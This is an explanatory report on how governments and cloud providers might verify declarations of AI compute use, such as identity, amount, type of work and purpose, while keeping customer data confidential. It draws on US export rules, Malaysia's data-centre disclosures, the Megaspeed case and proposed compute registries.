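# Verifying declarations of computing use without disclosing customer data

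## What a declaration of computing use says and what must stay confidential

A declaration of computing use is a statement to a public authority of who used computing capacity, how much they used, for what type of work and for what purpose. The capacity is in large data centres with AI chips, and many of the companies that run these centres rent it to others. These companies hold customer information that governments want and customers expect them to keep confidential. Checking a declaration confidentially means finding out whether it is true without reading the customer's data, code or models and, where the rule allows, without learning the customer's name.

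### Chips, work and speed

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that performs very many multiplications and additions at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs). Ordinary data centres rely on general-purpose processors, which suit routine, sequential jobs such as managing a company's records, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Cloud Computing*. AI data centres put accelerators in computers called nodes and connect the nodes into a cluster with a fast network, so that thousands of chips can share one job. Nvidia's H100 chip, from 2022, is a convenient unit for measuring computing capacity. Newer chips outperform it, but the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, says chips of its generation still power some of America's largest AI data centres.

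The chips do two main kinds of work. In training, a model works through a large dataset and adjusts its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. In inference, the finished model answers requests, as when a chatbot replies to a user. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) divides a model's life more finely, into design, training, enhancement and deployment. Enhancement is hard to classify on a declaration form. If a company runs a chatbot and refines it every week on fresh data, it does a little training on its inference chips, and it is unclear whether that work belongs in a box marked "inference".

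A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Total FLOP measures the amount of work done, while FLOP per second measures speed. Heim and colleagues want providers to estimate both, because a developer can split one training run across several providers or accounts and stay under a limit on total FLOP at each. The FLOP per second available to the developer may still reveal the run.

US export rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's listed speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, according to Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst*. The formula leaves out "sparsity", a shortcut that raises the advertised speed by skipping zeros. The H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 (989 × 16). Tom's Hardware arrives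 at half that because it treats the 989 as including sparsity. MUFG's *AI Chart Weekly* (2025) gives 15,800 for the H200, a later chip with more memory and, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, the same processing performance. Because TPP measures only speed, it can't be used to tell how long a chip ran or whether it was switched on.

For example, an invented company, customer A, rents 1,000 H100-class chips for 90 days and declares "inference for a retail chatbot". The chips have a combined rating of 15.8 million TPP and could perform at most about 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time if they ran without pause. The rental exceeds the 12 million TPP threshold in a US rule in force since 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence under this rule to send advanced chips to a data centre that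 gives companies with a Chinese parent, among others, more than that amount of remote computing.

### From the chip's owner to the person typing

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that remote access generally means using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre without receiving the chips. In guidance on an earlier, now-rescinded rule, the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS) acknowledged that different parties may own the building, guard it, own the chips, run their digital security and use the computing power.

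Suppose an investment company owns customer A's 1,000 chips. It may know only what it bought and to whom it leases the chips. The chips are in a colocation site, a building whose operator sells floor space, electricity and cooling. The operator can count racks and read the power meter but may not know who uses the machines.

The cloud provider, which runs the chips and rents them out, sees far more. Heim and colleagues used interviews and privacy policies to list what providers hold: names, billing addresses, payment details and internet addresses; the hardware a customer ordered and the hours of use; the cluster's power draw and network traffic; and, at some providers, how busy each chip is. By design, providers typically cannot inspect the code, data or settings of a training run. Some customers rent "bare metal", machines on which they install all the software themselves. The provider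 then sees less of what happens inside each node, but it still controls the network.

A reseller may buy capacity from the provider and sell it to customer A. The provider then has the reseller's name on file, and only the reseller knows who A is. Customer A knows its model, its code and how it divides the chips among jobs. Its customers are online shops that put the chatbot on their websites, and the shoppers who type into it may never have heard of A or the provider. If one of the shops used the chatbot for something else, A might not notice either.

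The provider therefore has the best measurements but is poorly placed to know what the work is for, while A knows its purpose and has the strongest motive to misreport it. When one firm both runs the data centre and develops the model, as Google does, it has both kinds of knowledge. Heim and colleagues point out that such a firm, or a provider with close financial ties to its customer, has unusually strong incentives to support a false report, so an authority cannot treat the provider's records as independent evidence.

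### Four claims in one sentence

Filled out, customer A's short declaration makes four claims.

**Identity** is the claim that A is the user. Because a genuine company with a genuine address can still be a front, the claim also covers A's owners and anyone on whose behalf A works. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the November rule covers access through an intermediary and calls for records of who directly or indirectly owns or controls a data centre's customers.

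**Amount** is the claim about 1,000 chips and 90 days. Those figures give the most computing A could have used, which Heim and colleagues call a compute budget. Actual use is lower, so a form must specify which of the two to report. A could truthfully report the full rental even though half the chips stood idle through November.

**Type of work** is the claim that the chips did inference. The same amount of computing could train one large model, train a dozen small ones or run a deployed model. Heim and colleagues imagine a developer who tells its provider that it trained several smaller models, each under a reporting threshold that one large model would have exceeded. The legal duty differs even though the total computing is the same.

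**Purpose**, declared here as "retail chatbot", is the hardest of the four claims to verify. A program that recommends shoes and one that writes propaganda can run the same model on the same chips, with much the same power draw and network traffic, so metering these does not establish the purpose.

Heim and colleagues propose that providers collect statements of intended use, statements about large jobs that customers run, or both. A customer may sincerely state its intended use and later use the computing differently, so verifying the declaration requires a subsequent record of actual use.

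### Correct and complete

A declaration can mislead by omission even if every statement in it is true. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) therefore ask that declarations be both correct, meaning that what A declared is true, and complete, meaning that A left out nothing it had to declare.

If A trains a new model on all 1,000 chips, its declaration is incorrect. If it runs the chatbot on 700 and trains on the other 300, what it says about the chatbot is true, but the declaration omits the training. A might also run the chatbot on all 1,000 chips, as declared, and rent another 1,000 from a second provider without telling anyone. Or the second cluster might be in a building that no authority knows about. Baker and colleagues treat undeclared use of known clusters and undeclared clusters as separate problems, since an inspector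 would look for them in different places.

Checking that a declaration is correct involves only chips the authority already knows about. Checking that it is complete, with no second rental left out, requires looking at the records of other providers, where most customers have nothing to declare and never agreed to an inspection. Completeness is therefore harder to verify without breaching confidentiality. It is also the check a cheat would try to exploit. Baker and colleagues reason that a party hiding a violation will choose whichever check is least likely to catch it, so a regime is roughly as strong as its weakest check. Even perfect proof of what A's 1,000 chips did is worth little if nobody checks whether A uses chips elsewhere.

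Checks that rely on sampling and approximation may not distinguish a small violation from statistical noise. Partly for this reason, Baker and colleagues consider only computing use that involves thousands of high-end chips working for several months. Customer A falls just below that range, and an omission of 300 chips for a week could be harder to find than they assume.

A true and complete declaration can describe forbidden work. Baker and colleagues separate checking whether the chips did the declared work from checking whether the rules allow it.

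### What customer A may need to keep secret

The first data to keep confidential are the shoppers' prompts, which include addresses, sizes and complaints about late parcels. Privacy law protects these more than most of A's business information. Heim and colleagues note that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protects the data of natural persons, while privacy rules typically place fewer constraints on data about companies. A's training data may also contain personal details and licensed material that A agreed to keep secret.

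A will also guard its code, including its methods for training and running the model. The weights are even more valuable, because anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. Baker and colleagues consider declarations of use more sensitive than declarations of who owns which cluster, because in their scheme a declaration of use would contain the weights and algorithms themselves, and anyone who has those gains a direct economic benefit.

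The scale and timing of a project can also be secret. A rival who learned that A had taken 1,000 chips from the first of October could guess that A expected a busy Christmas. If A had taken a much larger cluster, the rival might learn of a new model months early. Heim and colleagues favour some exchange of information among providers to catch customers who split their work between them, but warn that details of training runs are commercially sensitive and that sharing them could raise antitrust problems.

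Business relationships may also be confidential. A may not want others to know which provider it uses. The shops may not want their customers to know whose chatbot they are talking to. A reseller has reason to hide its customer list from the provider, which could approach those customers directly.

In principle, an authority can check A's declaration without anyone seeing prompts, code or weights. Scale, timing and the business relationship are harder to keep confidential because A has to declare them. They can stay hidden from rivals and the public, and a carefully drawn rule might require A to disclose less, such as whether it exceeded 12 million TPP but not by how much. Hiding them from the authority altogether would require a way to check a claim about a customer whose name the authority does not know.

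Some customers do not see the authority as neutral. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used its foreign-intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts, and they expect states to have strong incentives to misuse whatever access an oversight scheme gives them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) adds that hardware that monitors the largest AI projects could also be used to surveil people who use AI chips legitimately.

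### Provers, verifiers and the evidence between them

In computer security terms, the prover is the party whose declaration is being checked, and the verifier is the party checking it. Customer A is a prover when it declares its chatbot, and so is its provider when it reports how many chips it rented out. The verifier may be a government office, an independent auditor or, for some checks on A, the provider.

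Proposals for confidential checking often use two tools, commitments and attestations. A commitment is a short code, or hash, computed from a body of data. Any change to the data changes the code, and the code does not reveal the data. If A deposits a commitment to each day's log, it cannot rewrite the log for day 40 without detection when an auditor asks for it on day 90, although the commitment does not guarantee that the log was accurate when A wrote it. An attestation is a statement about a chip and the software it runs, signed with a secret key inside the hardware. Its reliability depends on how well the chip protects that key.

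Heim and colleagues start from metadata that providers largely hold already, and accept that it allows only coarse checks. Baker and colleagues would instead use these tools to check the prover's models, data and code inside a secured machine that both sides have examined and that releases little more than a verdict. The second approach could allow much finer checks, but it needs hardware that both sides trust, and Baker and colleagues expect current versions to be hackable.

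The kinds of evidence differ in which of A's claims they might reach.

| Kind of evidence | Claims it might reach | What it could add about customer A |
|---|---|---|
| Legal filing | All four, as assertions | A signed statement that A can be punished for if it is false |
| Compute registry | Identity of the operator, upper limit on amount | Whether the provider has 1,000 such chips at all |
| Documents that show need | Amount, purpose | Contracts with shops, forecasts of traffic |
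| Provider records, power meters, site visits | Identity, amount, type of work | Who paid, for how many chips and how long, and whether the load looks like inference |
| Attestation by chips | Amount, type of work | Which software ran on which chips |
| Recorded traffic and replay | Amount, type of work | Whether the declared model, run again on sampled requests, gives the recorded answers |
| Cryptographic proofs and joint totals | Amount, type of work | Whether A's rentals at all participating providers stay under a limit, without showing each one |
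| Summaries of content | Purpose | Whether the conversations are mostly about shopping |

In 2024 Heim and colleagues judged that providers could already account for the amount of computing in large jobs and could probably tell large-scale training from inference. They found that providers could not determine which model or dataset a customer used without seeing the customer's code or data. Reuel and colleagues still list both classifying and verifying computing jobs as open problems. Purpose is even harder to verify, since a verifier who knew exactly which model A ran would still not know what the shops and shoppers did with it. Most of the evidence in the table concerns the 1,000 chips that A declared. The verifier would learn of a second rental, if at all, from a registry, from totals that several providers compute together, or from a second provider's records.

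## Declarations governments require today

The newest declaration requirement comes from US export law and applies to the companies that supply and run chips rather than the customers who use them. On 19 November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. The rule takes effect immediately, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. BIS wants it to stop companies that are barred from buying advanced chips from renting the same chips in a third country.

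For years, US export rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this policy to an advisory opinion from January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014.

### The 759th chip

The supplier needs a licence above 12 million aggregate TPP only if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, that much computing to or for a company from a restricted country. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists these countries as Macau and 24 places under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. A company counts as coming from one of them if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there.

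Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' individual ratings. An H100 is rated at 15,824 TPP, so it takes 759 of them to exceed the 12 million threshold. Customer A's 1,000 chips are well over it, and would be even if A rented them only for a weekend, because running time doesn't affect the sum. An operator can therefore calculate the figure from a rental contract without looking at what the customer ran. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced and has now formally repealed, would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

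The threshold applies across "linked" data centres, which Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) describes as facilities whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. If A took 500 chips at each of two linked sites, the operator would have to count 1,000. If A instead rented 700 chips from each of two providers, at sites that weren't linked, each rental would come to about 11.1 million TPP, and the definition does not seem to combine them. A's second rental may therefore not have to be declared. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also finds it unclear whether an operator must add together the capacity it provides to separate restricted customers.

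### Customers of customers

A may not be safe even if it is, say, a Dutch company with a Dutch parent. The word "for" in the rule covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a restricted-country company, takes part in such training or provides models to such a company. If a Chinese-owned shop puts A's chatbot on its website, A arguably provides a model to that shop. It is then hard to determine how many of A's 1,000 chips count as serving the shop, since the same chips process requests from every shop's visitors.

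The provider can't answer the question from its own records because it doesn't know who A's customers are. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that data centres may have to amend their contracts with customers, and those customers may have to amend contracts with their own customers, so that the information reaches the data centre. A would then have to show its provider a list of shops that it may have promised to keep confidential.

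One exception removes the licence requirement for computing used only for a "commercial recommender system", a tool that ranks, filters or suggests products or content. Katten notes that the exception excludes any system that generates text or other new content, so A's chatbot, which recommends shoes by writing sentences, would not qualify. A shop that only sorted its catalogue by a shopper's past purchases could qualify. Its supplier would then have to tell BIS who the customer is, how much aggregate TPP the customer receives and what checks the supplier made.

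The same cluster could rank products during the day and train a language model at night, and the word "only" covers both uses. Katten also points to a contradiction in the rule, whose preamble gives operators that serve recommender systems 90 days before they need a licence. A company that plans to rely on the exception should therefore first confirm that the exception exists.

### When a data centre will not answer

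A supplier must obtain information on how the foreign data centre checks its customers and their owners, and must be able to show that information to BIS. If the data centre will not or cannot supply enough information, that is a red flag under the rule. Unless the supplier resolves it before shipping, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use.

Before November, a data centre could decline to discuss its customers and still expect a chip supplier to sell to it. Now its refusal counts as evidence against the supplier, so the supplier has good reason to sell elsewhere. A data centre that has promised its customers secrecy may have to break that promise or go without its next delivery of chips.

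In the wording that Holland & Knight quotes, the question is "whether any data center customers" are owned or controlled by people or companies from restricted countries, which an operator could answer with a yes or no. But a supplier that faces penalties for a wrong answer will probably want more detail. Katten advises companies to collect statements of intended use, including whether customers train models, and to write audit rights into their contracts. It gives lenders similar advice, so the bank that financed the data center could end up with information about a customer's ownership and plans.

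The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre buys its chips lawfully and later rents more than 12 million TPP to a company from a restricted country, the rule treats the change of use as a new transfer, even though no chip has moved. The operator then needs permission even if it had no part in importing the hardware.

Centres that already provide capacity on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that they must hold the licence by then, not just have applied for it. The transition clause refers to a "significant volume" of computing without defining it, but WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means the 12 million threshold.

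Another part of the rule now requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their intended use, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. In that case, the exporter must instead report to BIS each month. According to National Law Review, the reports list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, and the product, quantity, TPP and date. BIS could learn from these reports how many chips a US company's Malaysian data centre received in a given month, but not what anyone ran on them.

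The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also says that companies that breached an older control should disclose this voluntarily. It maintains that the control already applied where a restricted-country company bought the chips or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing. Some companies may have read the law differently in good faith. In May 2026 guidance, BIS (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licences for chips meant for restricted-country companies, but let bona fide data-centre operators continue to use the chips they had until further notice.

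BIS's authority to regulate rentals is open to argument. WilmerHale points out that the bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. Congress has not passed the bill. A company that objects to handing over customer information could challenge the rule by arguing that BIS lacks the authority to impose it.

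### Certificates and advance approval

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) eased chip sales to China ten months before it restricted rentals. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers Nvidia's H200, equivalent chips and weaker ones. BIS had normally refused applications to export these chips, but now reviews them case by case. According to the Federal Register notice, an exporter seeking this review must certify, among other things, that the United States has enough of the product, that the recipient has shown sufficient security procedures and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chips' performance.

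The law firm Pillsbury describes the conditions in more detail. The company that receives the chips must have know-your-customer procedures to screen out unauthorised remote users. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States. The laboratory must not be controlled from a restricted country and may test a sample it chooses from each batch.

Under these conditions, an outside laboratory measures the speed of the chips, which the manufacturer already publishes. A Chinese cloud company might have reason not to disclose who will use the chips, but on that question the exporter certifies only that the recipient has adequate procedures.

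The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created an earlier scheme that vetted data centres in advance. It introduced Data Center Validated End User status, which would let trusted foreign data centres obtain advanced chips more quickly. Applicants faced a thorough review and might have to give BIS detailed information about their customers and security, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers* (2024). The host government also had to give assurances.

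The BIS text sets conditions on physical, digital and personnel security. It also bars ties between the operator's corporate group or staff and military or intelligence end users. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) gives 15 January 2026 as the start date for a set of baseline security duties. The November 2026 rule abolished the data-centre scheme, but the general programme for validated end users remains.

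The abolished scheme was better in one respect for customers with secrets, because the data centre would have described them to a government reviewer. Under the present rule, the data centre answers to each company that sells it chips, and those companies may also supply the customers' competitors.

None of these schemes requires a cloud provider to answer the first question about its own customer, but a rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 would have. US cloud providers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large AI model that could help in cyberattacks. If customer A were foreign and its provider American, the provider would have had to verify A's identity, but it would not have had to file a training report for A's chatbot, which only runs a finished model. The department had not finalized the rule by January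 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the training reports.

### Malaysia looks for its customer list

The November rule affects companies outside the United States, and Malaysia has had particular trouble with it. The country has approved 117 data-centre projects, of which 55 were operating in November 2026. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 12 November that a new law would require data centres to disclose more information. The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026) lists their locations, operators, "hyperscale" (very large) customers, electricity use and the number of GPUs they import.

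That list covers identity and, roughly, the amount of computing, but not the type of work or its purpose, and a customer of A's size might not count as hyperscale. The electricity figures could provide a rough check on the chip numbers, since working chips draw power. Johari later narrowed the plan so that operators will have to declare only GPUs subject to US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The Digital Ministry expects to bring a data-centre bill to Parliament in 2027 if the government approves it, so the US licensing deadline in February will probably pass before Malaysia has its law.

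The trade ministry has no details from operators about their customers in China. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told the newspaper that this was understandable. Operators never had to disclose such information before, and most are bound by confidentiality agreements with clients. Colocation operators may not have this information at all. Tan wants the government to start with a secure, confidential reporting channel so that it can identify the affected facilities without exposing commercially sensitive information.

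The ministry also lacks more basic facts. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit to export advanced US AI chips or ship them through the country, but a company such as Speedmatrix, discussed below, can import them without one. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," Johari told Parliament on 1 December, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He has asked the US for a list of buyers and wants Nvidia to share its know-your-customer records.

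The US rule has chip suppliers ask data centres who their customers are, while Malaysia, which hosts the data centres, asks Nvidia, the largest chip supplier, who its buyers are. Colocation operators would have to ask their tenants, who may be renting the machines to somebody else. Malaysia could learn from Nvidia's list who bought the chips and perhaps where they were meant to go, but only the company that rents out the computing is likely to know who uses it.

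### Megaspeed and Speedmatrix

These questions became urgent with the case of Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia partner. US authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China. Its subsidiary Speedmatrix is a tenant in Malaysian data centres. *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit* (The Business Times, 2026) cites a New York Times analysis of trade records, which found that Speedmatrix received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology between June 2024 and June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

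Two allegations are in circulation, and settling each would take different evidence. The first is that chips were shipped to China. The Korea Times reports in *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026) that Singapore's authorities suspect servers sent through Singapore to Malaysia went on to other destinations, contrary to the declarations made in Singapore. The second is that chips stayed in Malaysia and a Chinese company used them remotely. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips on behalf of Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, in a data centre in Johor owned by the Malaysian company YTL.

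An inspector can test the first allegation by counting servers. Megaspeed said in December 2025 that BIS, the Malaysian trade ministry and Nvidia had made several on-site inspections and reviews and found no evidence of illicit transfers. The Business Times asked the ministry whether it had made such checks, at which sites and with what result, but received no reply before publication. On 13 November 2026 the ministry announced an investigation and said that Speedmatrix "has never been cleared" of wrongdoing. Outsiders cannot tell how much the inspections established without a published record of what the inspectors examined.

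Megaspeed has since hired a US law firm to inventory its chips and assess its compliance. According to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*, it did not disclose how many GPUs it owns, which models they are or what BIS examined. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said there was no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware had left the country. Even an inventory that found every chip in its rack would not settle the allegation about Alibaba, because chips stay in their racks when they are used remotely.

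YTL rejected as "completely untrue" the reports that its sites had played a part in passing Nvidia chips to customers from China. The company described its own role as supplying the space, electricity, cooling and network links, and said that it obeys the law.

Financial records bear more directly on remote use. Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity in South-East Asia and took some of their assets as security, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The source said such prepayments are common in the industry. Speedmatrix pledged its IT equipment and intellectual property to Apex. A loan against servers gives an authority a reason to ask whether the lender uses them, though it does not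 prove that the lender does. Such a loan can come to light without anyone reading a customer's data.

On 23 November the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed, Speedmatrix, Apex and four other companies to its Entity List. Companies on the list need a licence to receive US exports and rarely get one. Alibaba called Apex's listing a mistake and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips. This denial addresses the allegation of smuggling more directly than the allegation of remote use.

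The listing also shows that a declared identity can be unreliable. In 2024, Megaspeed named MSFusion, one of the blacklisted companies, as a wholly owned subsidiary. By 2026, Malaysian company filings listed WFCT Cayman Holdings as MSFusion's sole shareholder. MSFusion denies any equity relationship with Megaspeed, according to *Speedmatrix Among Three Malaysian Firms Added To US Trade Blacklist*. A data centre that checked MSFusion's owner only once, when it signed the contract, could have a record that was correct then but is now out of date.

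Malaysia's investment agency is advising data centres not to host or serve the listed companies. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) reports that DayOne Data Centers cut ties with Speedmatrix in early December. The blacklist gave operators a name to act on, whereas under the November rule they are expected to find the names themselves.

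A rack of 72 restricted Nvidia chips turned up in a data centre in Shanghai. The Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte traced the rack's serial numbers to a Malaysian customer, to which it had shipped the rack as a sample in late 2025, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Gigabyte said that it had held every export permit and signed agreements that barred resale to restricted destinations. Its records let it reconstruct the sale after the rack was found, but the agreements had not kept the rack out of Shanghai. Chips that could prove their location might have revealed the transfer sooner.

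Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore's government knows exactly how advanced chips are deployed in the country's data centres and can help US officials check, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Nvidia books 22 per cent of its chip revenue in Singapore, but only about 1 per cent comes from chips used there, so most of the chips that Singaporean companies buy never enter the territory that the government tracks.

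### Who would see A's name

In nearly all these schemes, the authority relies on documents that an interested party wrote. The exceptions are laboratory tests of chips, site visits and serial numbers on racks, which all concern hardware. US officials would mostly rely on the provider's account of its own checks to learn who a remote customer is and what that customer does, and that account would often reach them through the supplier that wants to sell the provider more chips.

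The rules specify what companies must disclose more clearly than who may see it afterwards. US export law generally keeps licence applications from being published, but this doesn't protect A from the chip supplier, the reseller or the lender, any of whom may hold A's details before anyone applies for a licence. In Malaysia, Johari wants Nvidia's information partly to create records in a public registry. If those records included quantities and dates, A's competitors could learn what A had hoped to conceal until Christmas.

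Tan's confidential channel is the only suggestion in the Malaysian debate that starts from this problem, though it is still only an aim. A modest version would require operators to disclose little confidential information. Each operator could tell the ministry whether it provides any restricted-country company with more than 12 million TPP, and the ministry could ask for names only if the answer was yes or it had reason to doubt a no. Cloud providers could answer from their contracts, as long as they knew who owned their customers. A colocation operator would first have to ask its tenants, and in Speedmatrix's case the tenant is the company under investigation.

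## How a compute registry can be built and its records protected

A compute registry is a record of large computing facilities, their operators and their declared uses, kept by an authority or on its behalf. Under present US rules, this information is spread across licence files, monthly export reports and chip suppliers' records. A registry would collect it in a standard format. Its designer has to decide what it includes, who holds it, who may query it and what should prompt a closer look. Each choice affects how much information a customer discloses.

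### A bank's duties, applied to chips

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) sets out an early and detailed design borrowed from banking. US law requires banks to identify their customers, find out who ultimately owns them, keep monitoring them and report suspicious activity.

Under this scheme, the provider would record a company's name, proof of incorporation, registered office, tax number, directors and board members. It would also record the date and place of birth, nationality, home address and identity document number of key staff and of every owner with at least a 25 per cent stake or substantial control. The customer would describe its purpose in general terms, and the provider would look into anyone the customer sublets to. The provider would keep all of this to itself unless the customer matched a "high-risk"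 profile defined by the government. The profile might include presence on the Entity List, money of unclear origin, directors with ties to a country of concern, or a request for far more computing than the leading models need.

Egan and Heim proposed starting the checks at a threshold of total FLOP, set at about the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of 2023. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can convert their bills into FLOP without looking at the customer's work. They would get warnings when a customer reached 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold, and would cut off any customer that reached it without passing the checks.

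Suppose the threshold were 10²⁵ FLOP. Customer A's 1,000 chips can perform at most 8.5 × 10²² FLOP a day, so A would trigger the 50 per cent warning on day 59 and finish its 90-day rental at 77 per cent. If it renewed, the next warning would come on day 94 and the full check on day 118. Egan and Heim meant to detect model development, not inference, but bills don't distinguish chip-hours used for one from those used for the other. A's chatbot would therefore trigger the warnings and the check unless the provider had other evidence that A wasn't training.

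A customer can also stay below a threshold by splitting its orders. When US law required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000, some customers broke their deposits into smaller ones, and the United States eventually made the splitting itself a crime. A compute rule could similarly outlaw order splitting, which would deter some cheats without requiring anyone to collect more data.

Parts of the 2023 design have since appeared in policy in altered form. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for checks on foreign cloud customers included the identity checks but stalled. The November 2026 rule sets a threshold, but measures it in total processing performance (TPP), and requires the chip supplier to ask the questions. It also applies to any company headquartered in a restricted country, whereas Egan and Heim proposed restricting only companies on the Entity List.

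### Keeping records without reporting them

In 2024 Heim and colleagues divided the provider's work into four roles. As a securer, the provider protects models and data from theft. As a record keeper, it keeps information about customers and their use of chips. As a verifier, it compares that use with what the customer said. As an enforcer, it limits or cuts off access.

Heim and colleagues separate all four roles from reporting. A provider could keep customer A's usage data for years and send the government nothing unless it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation or received a valid legal demand. Policymakers who only want to know how computing is distributed would get anonymous totals. For foreign customers, they suggest that a US provider might report to the allied government of the country where the customer is domiciled. If A is Dutch, the provider would send its file to the Dutch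 government, and the US government would get whatever the two governments had agreed to exchange.

Under this arrangement, the provider decides what counts as suspicious, and some providers own part of the customer's business. Heim and colleagues therefore propose spot checks, licences for providers, rewards or protection for whistleblowers, and a registry of chip sales that an inspector could use to check a provider's claims.

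The same paper describes a registry of facilities that the US government ordered and then abandoned. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report the location and capacity of any cluster that could exceed 10²⁰ operations per second and had a sufficiently fast network. That limit equals about 101,000 H100s, so A's cluster, at 1 per cent of it, would not have appeared. The European Union has a reporting duty with a much lower limit, but for energy policy. It requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use, installed power and data traffic. An H100 can draw 700 watts, so a Dutch building with A's 1,000 chips would be on the list, but A would not be named.

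### Serial numbers and customer files

The newest proposals are in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), which focuses on measures that BIS could introduce within about a year. One is a central registry that lists each chip's serial number and owner. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship the chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. An owner whose chips had been diverted to Shanghai, for example, would struggle to meet that deadline. But the registry would not show who is renting a chip that is still where it should be.

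One proposal is to record customers through an online compliance platform at BIS. Exporters would upload a standard report on each buyer above a certain size, covering its identity, owners, affiliates, sites and intended use. The report would also include the results of sanctions checks, any red flags and how the exporter resolved them, and a risk rating. The platform would compare these reports with export licences and shipping records and flag buyers with no report. This would help detect buyers that an exporter left out, because shipments to them would still appear in customs records. The same check would not work for rented computing, because a provider that left out a customer would have shipped nothing to that customer.

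Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud providers report each customer's total FLOP twice a year, calculated as peak speed × utilisation × active time × number of chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, A's figure would be 3.1 × 10²⁴, against a theoretical maximum of 7.7 × 10²⁴. The proposal was written before US export rules covered cloud access and was meant as preparation for possible limits. The limits introduced in November are set in TPP, so utilisation is irrelevant to them.

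| Design | What it records | Who holds it | Who may query it | What prompts a closer look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim | Company, directors, owners, general purpose, chip-hours | Provider | Government, for high-risk matches | FLOP threshold, high-risk profile |
| Heim and colleagues | Identity, amount, type of work | Provider | Regulator, on suspicion or legal demand | Use that doesn't fit the customer's account |
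| Avellar and Grunewald, chip registry | Serial numbers and owners | BIS | BIS, possibly accredited auditors | A chip that fails to arrive on time |
| Avellar and Grunewald, compliance platform | Identity, owners, sites, use, red flags, FLOP per customer | BIS | BIS | Missing report, mismatch, high-risk rating |

The designs differ most in who holds A's name, which could be the state, the provider, or an auditor who stands between them.

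### Names in a government database

Suppose the authority keeps a database with a row for every large customer. A's row lists its name, owners and provider, 1,000 chips, a start date of 1 October and the words "retail chatbot". If A rents another 1,000 chips elsewhere and the other provider reports honestly, both rentals appear under one name and an official can add them. This is the most convenient arrangement for checking completeness.

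A central database is the most damaging kind of registry to have stolen, because a thief who copied it would get every customer's records at once. A retailer's rivals could read its plans for Christmas, and a foreign intelligence service could see which companies were building up capacity and where. A corrupt official could do harm with a single look-up, which might turn up something a competitor would pay for. The authority can log every query and require a colleague to approve unusual ones, which helps it catch the culprit but doesn't recover the leaked information.

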